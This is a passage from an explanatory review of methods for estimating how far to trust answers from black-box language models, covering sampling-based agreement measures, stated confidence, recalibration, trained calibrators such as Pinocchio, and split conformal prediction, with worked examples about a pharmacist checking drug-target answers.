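| 3, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 0.4 | 1.05 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.4 | 1.33 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.2 | 1.61 |

Entropy distinguishes slightly more cases than self-consistency, since it separates a split between two rival answers from a majority with two stray ones. Both scores still produce many ties, which limit how well they can rank a large set of questions. Entropy is also not a probability, so the pharmacist can't compare 0.95 nats with her threshold of 0.8 unless she converts it to a probability using questions with known answers.

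The entailment model can also split answers that a person would treat as the same. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, Llama 2 70B Chat gave the launch date of a British satellite service as 1 October 1998 in some answers and as 1998 in others. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in different groups. The entropy was then high enough for the method to predict a confabulation, although Llama's answer was right.

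### Softer measures of agreement

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes many alternatives to sorting answers into strict groups. One of them, SelfCheckGPT, scores each sentence of the answer the user received. The entailment model estimates the probability that each of the K samples contradicts the sentence, and the average of these probabilities is the sentence's uncertainty score.

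Unlike semantic entropy, which scores the question, SelfCheckGPT scores a particular answer. If the pharmacist had received "KRAS G12C", two of the five samples above would contradict it, giving a score near 0.4. If she had received "EGFR", four would contradict it, giving a score near 0.8. The semantic entropy would be 0.95 in both cases.

Graph-based measures treat each answer as a point and connect the points by how strongly the answers support each other. In the degree measure, the strength of a connection sᵢⱼ is the average of two probabilities: that answer i entails answer j, and that answer j entails answer i. The uncertainty is one minus the average strength over all K² pairs, including each answer paired with itself:

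U = 1 − (1 / K²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

If every sᵢⱼ were exactly 0 or 1, the sotorasib example would have 9 + 1 + 1 = 11 agreeing pairs out of 25, and U would be 0.56. In practice, the strengths take values between 0 and 1. For example, "1998" and "1 October 1998" would have a connection strength of about 0.5, because the second entails the first but not the reverse, so they count as partly agreeing.

A third method, SPUQ (Sampling with Perturbation for Uncertainty Quantification), rewords the question several times and compares the resulting answers with the answer to the original. It averages the similarities, giving more weight to rewordings that are closer to the original question. SPUQ can also vary the temperature, but rewording alone works on models whose temperature users can't set.

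According to Wang and Zhang, repeating a question mainly measures aleatoric uncertainty, and rewording it adds information about epistemic uncertainty. The sotorasib example suggests that repetition can also reflect epistemic uncertainty. That question has one right answer, so the variation under a single wording comes from the model's poor knowledge and not from the question.

### Whether right answers agree more

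All these measures assume that a model's right answers resemble its other answers more than its wrong ones do. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues tested this assumption in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025), using eight datasets covering question answering, summarization and the translation of questions into SQL database queries. They drew 30 answers to each question, five at each of six temperatures, and measured how similar each pair was, mostly by the share of words in common.

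On every dataset, right answers were on average more similar to the model's other answers than wrong answers were, though the size of the difference varied. The pattern was weaker for a DeepSeek model fine-tuned on an SQL dataset than for a CodeLlama model that was not. Xiao and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may make wrong answers less varied, but the two models also came from different developers, so fine-tuning may not be the whole explanation.

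They then used an answer's average similarity to the others as its confidence score. The best version reached an AUROC of 0.85 on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, and 0.76 on SQL queries. Using the average log-probability of an answer's tokens as the score gave 0.75 and 0.62. The CoQA result may overstate how well the method works, because the researchers also judged correctness by word overlap with a reference answer, so a right answer in unusual wording could be scored as both dissimilar and wrong. The SQL result avoids this problem because they ran each query and checked what it returned.

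Mixing temperatures widened the gap in agreement between right and wrong answers. Users of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Sonnet 5.5 can't mix temperatures, so they may find agreement less informative than these tests suggest. In *SIMBA UQ*, Bhattacharjya, Ganesan and colleagues (2025) use small labelled training sets to turn similarities between answers into confidence scores, and report better calibration than their baselines.

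Semantic entropy also did well in its developers' tests. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers to each question from six open-weight models on five datasets, which included trivia, biomedical questions and mathematical word problems. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), which is based on a model's true-or-false judgement of its own answer, and 0.691 for entropy over wordings. However, P(True) seemed to improve with model size, and the researchers noted that it might become more competitive in very capable models. They tested models from the Llama 2 generation, so the ranking of semantic entropy and P(True) needed to be tested again on newer models.

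### Twenty-four methods compared

In June 2026, Wang and Zhang tested 24 black-box methods on four models: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 mini. They used three datasets with free-text answers, TriviaQA (general trivia), HotpotQA (questions that need several facts) and CoQA, and a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. From each dataset, they used 500 questions for evaluation and up to 50 more for tuning. For methods that repeat a question, they drew five samples at temperature 1. GPT-5.1 judged the free-text answers.

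The table shows averages over the three free-text datasets and four models. For the first four methods, the second figure in each column comes from averaging stated confidence over five samples, after grouping the answers by meaning.

| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| One answer and a number, after reasoning | 0.722 → 0.808 | 0.235 → 0.121 |
| Two candidates with probabilities | 0.746 → 0.820 | 0.210 → 0.119 |
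| Full distribution over candidates | 0.771 → 0.825 | 0.141 → 0.086 |
| Confidence in words | 0.698 → 0.790 | 0.254 → 0.146 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.761 | 0.156 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.783 | 0.151 |
| Degree measure | 0.782 | 0.135 |
| SPUQ | 0.776 | 0.145 |
| Average embedding similarity | 0.765 | 0.208 |
| SINdex (embedding groups) | 0.771 | 0.203 |
| DiNCo | 0.817 | 0.127 |
| SteerConf | 0.826 | 0.162 |

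With the three numerical prompts, repeating the request for a number raised mean AUROC from 0.72–0.77 to 0.81–0.83 and cut mean ECE by 39–48%. Agreement alone did less well, as measures that used five samples but ignored the model's stated confidence had about the same AUROC as a single request for a full distribution (0.771).

The benefit was much smaller for GPT-5 mini. With the first prompt in the table, its average AUROC over the three datasets rose from 0.766 to 0.791, while Qwen3-30B's rose from 0.665 to 0.807. GPT-5 mini's stated confidence was already the most informative of the four before sampling, so it had less to gain. With the full-distribution prompt, its average fell slightly because a large drop on CoQA outweighed gains on the other two datasets. GPT-5 mini was the only closed model tested, so the result may not hold for others, but it is the closest of the four to what many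 users pay for.

Measures based on entailment generally ranked answers better than those based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Two answers that differ only in a date can have very similar embeddings, but an entailment model should detect that they contradict each other. Semantic entropy uses entailment, yet its AUROC was lower than that of both embedding measures in the table. One likely reason is that it can take only seven values with five samples, whereas SelfCheckGPT and the degree measure keep the entailment probabilities and so produce fewer ties. The differences are small, since the 11 agreement measures on free-text questions all averaged between 0.756 and 0.783.

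The ECE figures for these measures are harder to compare because many of the measures do not produce a probability. Wang and Zhang had to convert those scores to probabilities first, and the ECE depends partly on the conversion.

Two of the strongest methods combine agreement among answers with the model's stated confidence. DiNCo scales down the stated confidence if the model also gives high confidence to incompatible answers, then averages the result with self-consistency. SteerConf asks the same question with instructions that range from very cautious to very confident. It multiplies the average stated confidence by one factor for how stable that confidence was and another for how often the answers agreed.

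SteerConf had the highest mean AUROC, but it beat the averaged full-distribution prompt by only 0.001, and that prompt was much better calibrated. On CoQA, SteerConf gave GPT-5 mini an ECE of 0.440 even though 96.4% of the model's answers were correct. Wang and Zhang think the model reacted too strongly to the most cautious instruction.

No method did best in every test. SteerConf ranked answers best on HotpotQA and DiNCo did on CoQA, while the averaged full-distribution prompt did best overall on TriviaQA. For GPT-5 mini, asking for two candidates and averaging over five samples ranked answers best.

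The ranking of methods changed again on multiple-choice questions. The best method on TruthfulQA, with a mean AUROC of 0.858, asks the model to argue for each option before assigning probabilities. Averaging the two-candidate prompt over five samples scored 0.848, and semantic entropy scored 0.692. A model may give the same wrong answer every time when a TruthfulQA question involves a misconception. For multiple-choice questions, it is therefore better to ask for probabilities over the options than to rely on agreement alone.

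### How sampling can make calibration worse

On CoQA, repeated sampling made GPT-5 mini's confidence less accurate. With the prompt for reasoning, an answer and a number, its ECE rose from 0.0104 with one request to 0.1082 with five, and its Brier score rose from 0.041 to 0.086.

With a single response, 95.6% of the answers were correct and the stated confidence was already close to this, so there was little room for improvement. Wang and Zhang suggest that a few inconsistent samples then pulled the averaged confidence below the accuracy. Suppose the model states 0.95 in all five samples, but one sample has a different answer and so adds nothing to the majority answer's score, which becomes 4 × 0.95 / 5 = 0.76. If this happened on half of the questions, the average confidence would fall to about 0.86 while about 95% of the answers were still correct.

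A sample that seems to disagree with the rest may still be correct. Wang and Zhang suspect that GPT-5 mini varies its wording more than the other models do when the meaning is the same, which can make its answers look inconsistent.

The same lowering of confidence helps on hard questions. Qwen3-4B answered only about a quarter of the HotpotQA questions correctly, and its stated confidence was far too high. Sampling brought its confidence closer to its accuracy, reducing its ECE from 0.643 to 0.319. Averaging over samples therefore reduces overconfidence, but it can make a well-calibrated model underconfident.

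This prompt improved the ranking of GPT-5 mini's answers on CoQA, raising AUROC from 0.682 to 0.727, even though it made ECE ten times larger. The extra samples would still help a user decide which answers to check first. However, a user who compares the score with a fixed threshold would check too many correct answers unless she recalibrated the score.

### Two samples and a stated confidence

Repeated sampling might be less informative for models that reason at length before they answer. Such a model can consider several answers and discard most of them within one response, so its final answers may agree more often, including when they are wrong. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* on three open-weight models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

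They used 17 tasks in mathematics, other sciences and the humanities, a group in which they included law and business. For each question they generated ten responses, each with a stated confidence, and repeatedly drew K of them to estimate how well a user with K samples would do. They compared self-consistency (SC), the average stated confidence of the samples that gave the majority answer (VC), and an equal mix of the two:

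Combined score = 0.5 · SC + 0.5 · VC

The average AUROCs were:

| Score | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, 8 samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Self-consistency, 2 samples | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Self-consistency, 8 samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined, 2 samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
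| Combined, 8 samples | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

On average, the combined score with two samples did better than either signal alone with eight. Part of the reason is that self-consistency can take only two values with two samples, 1 if the answers match and 0.5 if they don't, and stated confidence breaks the ties. A disagreement also lowers the combined score by 0.25, which can outweigh a large difference in stated confidence. For example, an answer with a stated confidence of 0.95 scores 0.725 if the two samples differ, which is lower than the 0.75 for an answer with a stated confidence of 0.5 whose samples match.

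Del and colleagues varied the weight on self-consistency in the mix from 0 to 1 and found nearly the same AUROC over a wide range. It fell only when one of the two signals had little or no weight. The signals were least correlated, and combining them helped most, when there were few samples.

Their results support the worry about long reasoning, at least for agreement on its own. When they ran gpt-oss-20b with low and high reasoning effort and compared the two at equal token use, self-consistency was markedly weaker with high effort, while stated confidence remained strong. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the self-consistency of Qwen3-30B-A3B reached an AUROC of only 0.597 with eight samples, compared with 0.777 for the same model's stated confidence.

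Agreement still did better on some tasks. In law, self-consistency over eight samples had an AUROC of 0.668, compared with 0.594 for stated confidence. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the figures were 0.900 and 0.817. On both tasks, two combined samples also did slightly worse than eight samples of self-consistency, so the combination is better on average but not in every subject.

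AIME also probably inflates the average gain in mathematics. It contributed only 60 problems but counted for a third of the mathematics average. Moving from one stated confidence to the two-sample combination raised AUROC by 0.231 on AIME, but by 0.090 on GSM8K and 0.068 on the largest mathematics task. Without AIME, the average gain in mathematics would be about 0.08, not far above the 0.064 in the other two fields. Del and colleagues attribute the stronger results in mathematics to training that concentrates on it, but their data give little support for a large difference.

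Del and colleagues measured only AUROC, so their results do not show whether 80% of answers with a combined score of 0.8 are correct. They also tested no closed frontier models, choosing mid-sized open models so that sampling them many times would be practical. GPT-5 mini gained little from sampling in Wang and Zhang's benchmark, so a user of a stronger closed model should test the two-sample method before paying for it on every question.

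### What the extra samples cost

Each additional sample repeats the full reasoning, which is often much longer than the answer. Del and colleagues allowed up to 60,000 tokens per sample. Suppose a vendor charges $10 per million output tokens and a typical response uses 10,000, most of them hidden reasoning. One response then costs $0.10, and ten cost $1.

Extra samples are cheap for the pharmacist, who pays $20 to check an answer. Four of them cost her $0.40 per question, so she breaks even if they save one unnecessary check in every 50 questions. A company that answers a million questions a day would pay an extra $400,000 a day to take four more samples per question, and might use them only for questions where an error is expensive.

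The entailment model adds comparatively little computation. Comparing every pair of K answers in both directions takes K(K − 1) judgements, or 20 for five answers and 90 for ten, but a small model can make them quickly on the user's own computer. Waiting time need not grow much either, because the user can send all the requests for answers at once.

The second sample improves the uncertainty estimate the most. In Del and colleagues' tests, going from two combined samples to eight raised AUROC by only 0.042 in mathematics and about 0.02 in the other fields. Adding stated confidence to the samples takes almost no extra computation, since the model can write the number in the same response as the answer. It therefore makes sense to ask for a confidence score in the first two responses before generating a third.

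## The view that confidence must be learned from labelled outcomes

A score built from two samples and a stated confidence may rank answers well, but its formula doesn't guarantee that answers scoring 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Whether they are depends on the model and the questions, and users can find out only by checking some answers. Supporters of a third view therefore conclude that users should collect answers they know to be right or wrong and fit the confidence score to them.

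*Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) adds the practical argument that a careful user needs labelled answers anyway, to test a confidence score before relying on it, and might as well use them to improve the score. This applies even to scores obtained without labels, by asking the model for a number or repeating a question. The pharmacist would spend $2,000 looking up 100 answers at $20 each, and would recover it if better scores later saved her 100 unnecessary checks.

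### Correcting a score with known answers

Recalibration is the simplest use of labels. Platt scaling, which John Platt invented for an older kind of classifier, adjusts a score with just two numbers, a slope a and an intercept b. It converts the score c to log-odds, ln(c / (1 − c)), and then computes

c′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a · ln(c / (1 − c)) + b)))

A program chooses the a and b that make the observed labels most probable.

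Suppose the program arrives at a slope of 0.4 and an intercept of −0.5. A stated confidence of 0.90 has log-odds of ln 9, or about 2.20. Then 0.4 × 2.20 − 0.5 ≈ 0.38, and 1 / (1 + e^−0.38) ≈ 0.59. By the same calculation, 0.99 becomes 0.79, so the pharmacist should check even this model's answers with a stated confidence of 99%. A stated 100% has infinite log-odds, so the program must first lower it to a value such as 0.999.

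Histogram binning makes no assumption about the shape of the curve relating score to accuracy. *A Survey of Calibration Process for Black-Box LLMs* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the popular methods for closed models. The user sorts labelled answers into bins by score and replaces every score in a bin with the bin's accuracy. This takes more labels than Platt scaling. If 100 answers fall evenly into ten bins, each bin has only ten, and if a bin's true accuracy is 0.8, the estimate has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10), or about 0.13.

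Isotonic regression also follows the data, but its fitted curve never decreases. Suppose a user has 100 labelled answers at each of three scores, and 50 are right at 0.7, 70 at 0.8 and 60 at 0.9. Binning would score the answers at 0.9 lower than those at 0.8. Isotonic regression pools the two groups and gives both 130/200, or 0.65.

Platt scaling with a positive slope keeps every pair of answers in the same order, so it doesn't change the AUROC. Isotonic regression can change the AUROC a little because pooling creates ties. In the example, right answers at 0.9 outrank wrong answers at 0.8 in 60 × 30 = 1,800 pairs, and wrong answers at 0.9 outrank right answers at 0.8 in 40 × 70 = 2,800 pairs. Pooling turns all 4,600 pairs into ties. Each tie counts as half a win, so these pairs contribute 2,300 wins instead of 1,800. With 180 right and 120 wrong answers in total, the AUROC rises by 500 /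 (180 × 120), or about 0.02.

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed for neural networks in 2017, is simpler still. It divides every logit, the raw number a model computes for each option, by one fitted number, T, before the logits are converted to probabilities. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. Black-box users can't apply the method in its original form because they don't have access to the logits.

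Temperature scaling can also be applied to a stated confidence by dividing its log-odds by T, which is Platt scaling with a slope of 1/T and no intercept. A score of 0.5 always stays at 0.5, so no value of T can bring a score of 0.9 below 0.5, even if only 30% of the answers with that score are right. This limitation may be why the method worked poorly for Mbacke and colleagues on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, where it only cut the ECE of GPT-4.1's stated confidence from 0.325 to 0.183.

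### Training a calibrator on several signals

Better ranking requires information that the original score lacks. An external calibrator is a meta-model trained on labelled answers to predict whether the target model's answers are correct. *Post-hoc Uncertainty Learning using a Dirichlet Meta-Model* (Shen, Bu and colleagues, 2022) attaches its meta-model to the intermediate layers of image classifiers, but a black-box user has to build the calibrator's inputs from text.

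Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, measured how much a model's answers changed when they altered the prompt. They translated the text into French and back, reordered sentences that contained names, repeated one such sentence, and removed common words such as "the". They also sampled several answers to the unchanged prompt. For each of these five strategies, they counted the distinct meanings among the answers and measured how many words the answers shared. For longer answers, they also split an answer in two and estimated the probability that the parts contradicted each other.

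The results are the inputs x₁, x₂ and so on to a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σⱼ wⱼ · xⱼ)))

This is Platt scaling with several inputs instead of one. The method beat earlier black-box methods by more than 10% in AUROC in some tests, and a calibrator trained on one model's answers also worked on other models' answers on the same dataset. The results may be somewhat inflated because Pedapati and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it shared enough words with a reference answer, and word overlap was also one of the calibrator's inputs.

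In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) trained combinations of existing confidence scores, including stated confidence, semantic entropy and other measures of agreement. They tested two models from Google and two from OpenAI. The best trained combination ranked answers better than the best single score in 30 of 32 pairings of model and dataset. The simplest combinations often stopped improving after 100 to 200 labelled answers, while random forests, which average many decision trees, needed 300 to 500.

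On the five sets of short questions, the best combination of black-box scores beat the best single score in 19 of 20 cases, but most of the gains were small, averaging about 0.03 in AUROC. The improvement in calibration is more useful, since many single scores were badly calibrated and the best combination had an ECE below 0.06 in every setting.

### Learning from similar questions

A model's record on similar questions is another possible source of information. *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only* (Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) introduced APRICOT, which trains a small language model to predict a larger one's confidence. The method converts each training question to an embedding, groups questions with similar embeddings, and computes the share of questions in each group that the large model answered correctly. The small model then learns to predict the accuracy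 of a question's group from the question and an answer.

If a group contains ten questions and the large model gets seven right, the target is 0.7 for all ten answers, including the three wrong ones. This resembles the ECE, which also compares confidence with the accuracy of a group, except that the questions are grouped by topic instead of by score. The small model gets smoother targets than 0 and 1, but it learns how reliable the large model is on a kind of question, and much less about whether a particular answer is right. Ulmer and colleagues also tried training directly on whether each answer was correct.

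The APRICOT experiments used about 12,000 training questions from each of two datasets, with GPT-3.5 and the open model Vicuna 7B as target models. According to Ulmer's thesis, *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024), APRICOT had a higher AUROC than the baselines throughout. Ulmer also warns that the clustering requires good embeddings and plenty of data, and that the calibrator may fail on unfamiliar questions.

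Mbacke and colleagues got very different results when they ran APRICOT with its default settings on GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of it. APRICOT's AUROC was between 0.41 and 0.54, and its ECE reached 0.966 on a set of science questions. An ECE that high requires scores near 0 when nearly all the answers are right, or near 1 when nearly all are wrong. This looks more like failed training than a weak method, and Mbacke and colleagues acknowledge that tuning would probably help.

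Their own method looks up the 20 most similar questions in a labelled reference set. It then gives a simple classifier three inputs: whether the model answered each of the 20 correctly, how similar each one is, and existing confidence scores. On four datasets of 4,326 to 10,000 questions each, its ECE never exceeded 0.040 for the GPT-4.1 models.

The record on similar questions improved the ranking only slightly. Adding it to a single stated confidence raised the AUROC by an average of 0.015 across the twelve pairings of model and dataset. When the classifier also had measures of agreement from 21 responses, it beat the better of stated confidence and agreement by an average of 0.032, close to the gain that Chauhan and colleagues found. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.632. Adding the record on similar questions raised this to 0.667, and adding the agreement measures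 raised it further to 0.782, but agreement alone reached 0.769.

### Open models as stand-ins

A user can also estimate a closed model's confidence in an answer by giving an open model the same question and using the token probabilities it assigns to that answer. This works to the extent that the same questions are difficult for both models.

*Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023) tested the use of a stand-in model's probabilities on twelve question-answering datasets, at a time when GPT-4's interface did not return probabilities. The stand-in's probabilities ranked answers better than stated confidence on nine of the twelve, even though the stand-in was often a weaker model. For GPT-4, stated confidence scored 80.5% on average, and combining it with the stand-in's probabilities scored 84.6%. A random score would have got about 73.5% on this measure, so it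 is not AUROC.

A stand-in model can't detect errors that only the closed model makes. Its raw probabilities are also a poor estimate of how often the closed model is right. Xie and colleagues attribute this poor calibration to differences in how the two models generate text. The stand-in's probability is therefore more useful as one input to a fitted calibrator than as a confidence score on its own.

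### Pinocchio

The calibrators above work on one dataset or one target model at a time. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) trained a single calibrator for many models and many kinds of question. It fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model with 8 billion weights, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

The input consists of the name of the benchmark, the name of the target model, the question with any image, and the first 800 characters of the answer. The prompt ends by asking whether the answer is correct, with (i) for no and (ii) for yes. Pinocchio's confidence score comes from the logits z for these two options:

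P(correct) = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_no) + exp(z_yes))

These logits come from the calibrator, which runs on the user's computer, so the target model can remain a black box. One pass takes about 0.1 seconds on a single GPU. A text-only version with a tenth of the weights performed about as well.

For training, Hayes and colleagues collected 32,419 responses from seven models (Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6, Kimi 3, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B). The questions came from 20 benchmarks, nine text-only and eleven with images. The researchers favoured benchmarks on which strong models answer between 20% and 80% of questions correctly, because these models make few mistakes on popular tests, which leaves a calibrator little to learn from. They kept all responses to the same question together when splitting the data into training and test sets.

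The main test used 1,953 responses. The researchers' breakdowns of this set cover only GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, but a separate test on the other four source models gave a similar AUROC of 0.856.

| Method | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, raw | 0.610 | 0.326 | 0.299 |
| Stated confidence, Platt scaling | 0.610 | 0.232 | 0.034 |
| Stated confidence, isotonic regression | 0.644 | 0.231 | 0.009 |
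| Response length | 0.566 | 0.237 | 0.028 |
| Stated confidence and length | 0.649 | 0.229 | 0.021 |
| GPT-5 mini as judge | 0.532 | 0.257 | 0.110 |
| Pinocchio | 0.863 | 0.164 | 0.107 |

Pinocchio ranks answers far better than the other single-response methods. The researchers also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over fixed options, on text questions only. It reached an AUROC of 0.666, compared with 0.868 for Pinocchio on the same responses.

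### A better ranking with a worse ECE

Pinocchio's ECE is 0.107, about three times the 0.034 of Platt-scaled stated confidence. This is partly because the researchers fitted the Platt curve on half of the test data and made no such adjustment to Pinocchio. But the Brier score shows that the lower ECE would be of little use to the pharmacist.

If a score is perfectly calibrated, a share c of the answers with score c are right, so their average squared error is c(1 − c). Averaging this over all answers gives

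Brier = p̄(1 − p̄) − Var(c)

where p̄ is the overall accuracy and Var(c) is the variance of the scores. About 53.4% of the answers in the test were right, so a constant score of 0.534 would have a Brier score of 0.249. Platt-scaled stated confidence had 0.232. The difference of 0.017 implies that its scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.13. Most were close to 0.53, and few would reach the pharmacist's threshold of 0.8, so she would still check nearly everything.

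With Pinocchio, a user could accept 27% to 35% of responses unchecked, depending on the model, using a threshold that kept 90% of accepted answers correct. Platt scaling on 100 labelled answers per model cut Pinocchio's average ECE across the three models from 0.096 to 0.064 and left its AUROC unchanged.

### New models and 100 labels

Hayes and colleagues then applied Pinocchio to thirteen models from eight organisations that had contributed nothing to its training. Its AUROC averaged 0.814 and ranged from 0.783 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.863 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The AUROC was 0.804 on 380 responses from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released after the researchers had trained the calibrator.

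This transfer depended on including weaker models in the training data. On eleven of the unseen models, a calibrator trained only on the four strongest source models had an average AUROC of 0.649. Adding GPT-5 mini raised it to 0.778, and adding GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 raised it to 0.814. GPT-5 mini's responses enlarged the training set by less than a quarter, so the kind of mistakes they contained probably mattered more than the number of responses.

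Pinocchio's probabilities transferred less well than its ranking. Its ECE averaged 0.259 on four unseen open models. Fitting a correction to 100 labelled answers from each model reduced this to 0.076 with Platt scaling and 0.058 with isotonic regression. Users should therefore expect to label about 100 of their own model's answers before reading the released calibrator's scores as probabilities. A later change in the model or the questions can make the correction inaccurate.

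### Comparison with repeated sampling

In the main comparison with repeated sampling, Hayes and colleagues drew five answers to each text question from Qwen3-VL-8B to avoid the expense of sampling the closed models. With these samples, semantic entropy and self-consistency had AUROCs of 0.467 and 0.466. Both methods assume that the samples come from the model whose answer is being judged, so these results are weak evidence of how well the methods would work on GPT-5.2's own answers.

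They also ran fairer tests on three open models, which they could sample directly. They drew ten answers from Llama 3.1 8B to each of 700 difficult text questions from seven benchmarks. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.476, self-consistency 0.477, and SPUQ, which rewords the question, 0.482. The best sampling method reached 0.574 and Pinocchio 0.811. Drawing 40 answers instead of ten did not improve semantic entropy's score. The same code gave it an AUROC of 0.740 on TriviaQA, so a programming error is unlikely. The gap was similar on two larger models, with more than 1,500 responses from each. The best sampling method had an AUROC of 0.588 on Granite 4.1 30B, compared with 0.806 for Pinocchio, and 0.553 on Devstral 2 24B, compared with 0.836.

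The researchers suggest two reasons sampling did so badly. A model may repeat the same wrong reasoning every time, and an entailment model trained on short sentences may fail to group answers that run to several paragraphs. The sampling methods did better on some benchmarks with short answers. On Llama's answers to mathematical olympiad problems, for example, SPUQ had an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.783 for Pinocchio, but Llama got only six of those 100 problems right, so neither figure is precise.

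The researchers did not test a mix of self-consistency and stated confidence from the same samples, which was the strongest low-compute method in Del and colleagues' study. It is therefore unclear how much of Pinocchio's advantage would remain if it were compared with that mix on the same questions.

### Question difficulty and benchmark identity

A calibrator could get a high AUROC without judging the answers, by giving every response the overall accuracy on its benchmark as its score. In Pinocchio's test set, 88% of responses to one benchmark were right, but only 17% of responses to another. Based on the accuracies that Hayes and colleagues report, this method would have an AUROC of about 0.75 on the main test, higher than every baseline in the table, and about 0.81 on the Llama questions, the same as Pinocchio's.

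Pinocchio uses the names of the benchmark and the target model in its input. Removing both names lowered its AUROC from 0.863 to 0.813, while removing only the model's name lowered it to 0.850, so the benchmark's name matters more. Real questions don't come with a benchmark's name, so 0.813 is the more realistic figure for most users.

Knowing which benchmark an answer comes from can't fully explain Pinocchio's results, because it also ranks answers within each benchmark. Its AUROC, computed separately on each of the 20 benchmarks, averaged 0.793. It also did about as well on benchmarks left out of training (0.875) as on those included (0.877).

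To control for difficulty, they selected 397 questions that some source models had answered correctly and others had not. A score based only on the question would be the same for every response to that question, so its AUROC within each question would be 0.5. Pinocchio averaged 0.726. They also replaced each response with another model's response to the same question but kept the original model's name in the input. Pinocchio's scores still predicted whether the new response was correct, with an AUROC of 0.705. With the question left blank, its AUROC on the full test set was 0.805, so most of its signal comes from the response.

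These tests make it very unlikely that Pinocchio measures only difficulty, but they don't show what it detects in a response. It may detect the style of a stronger model, whose answers are right more often, even when the response is attributed to another model. Obvious hedging is not the main clue, since adding or deleting phrases such as "I think" changed the AUROC by less than 0.02.

The difference between benchmarks matters most to a company whose users ask about everything, because the company can send whole categories of difficult questions to a human reviewer. The pharmacist's questions are all of one kind, so the results within a single benchmark are a better guide for her. Pinocchio's AUROC was 0.958 on LiveBench, which mixes mathematics, coding and reasoning, but only 0.671 on chemistry questions and 0.653 on graduate-level science. The pharmacist can't tell which of these benchmarks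 her questions resemble until she has labelled some of the answers.

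## The view that users need error guarantees rather than scores

Suppose the pharmacist's hospital lets her use a model only if at most 10% of the answers she relies on are wrong. She can't prove that she meets this limit from confidence scores alone, because even recalibrated scores such as Pinocchio's are only approximately calibrated. Supporters of a fourth view argue that a user with a fixed limit needs a procedure with a proven error rate, and that she can have one even if the underlying score is poor.

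Conformal prediction, the best-known procedure of this kind, uses labelled examples to build answer sets that contain the correct answer at a chosen rate. The share of sets that contain the correct answer is called coverage. A poor score makes the sets larger but does not lower their coverage.

### How split conformal prediction works

In split conformal prediction, the most common version, the user calibrates on questions that she did not use to design the score.

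She begins with a nonconformity score, s(x, y), which measures how badly an answer y fits a question x. A simple choice is one minus the share of sampled answers that agree with y, so an answer that appears in 12 of 20 samples scores 0.4.

She then takes n questions with known answers, called the calibration set, and computes the score of the correct answer to each one. A high score means that the model rarely gave the correct answer. After sorting the n scores, she sets the threshold q to the k-th smallest, where

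k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

Here α is the error limit, and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new question, the prediction set contains every answer that scores no higher than the threshold:

C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q}

The proof rests on exchangeability, which means that the calibration questions and the new question are equally likely to have come in any order. Drawing them all at random from the same source is enough. The user doesn't know the score of the correct answer to the new question, but without ties it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1 among all the scores. The set contains the correct answer exactly when that rank is k or lower, so

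P(correct answer in C(x)) = k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

Rounding up adds at most 1 / (n + 1) to the coverage. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) show the same bound for their version of the method in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*.

The guarantee holds however poor the score is. With a random score, the set for a four-option question would contain about 3.6 options on average and still include the right one 90% of the time. But the guarantee requires exchangeability, so coverage can fall if the questions or the model change after calibration.

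### An example with 99 labelled questions

With 99 labelled questions and an error limit of 10%, k = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If this score is 0.85, the set for a new question contains every answer that makes up at least 15% of the samples.

The pharmacist asks the model 20 times which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. It answers KRAS G12C 12 times, KRAS G12D five times, EGFR twice and HER2 once. These answers score 0.4, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.95, so her set contains KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D, and she looks up which of the two is right.

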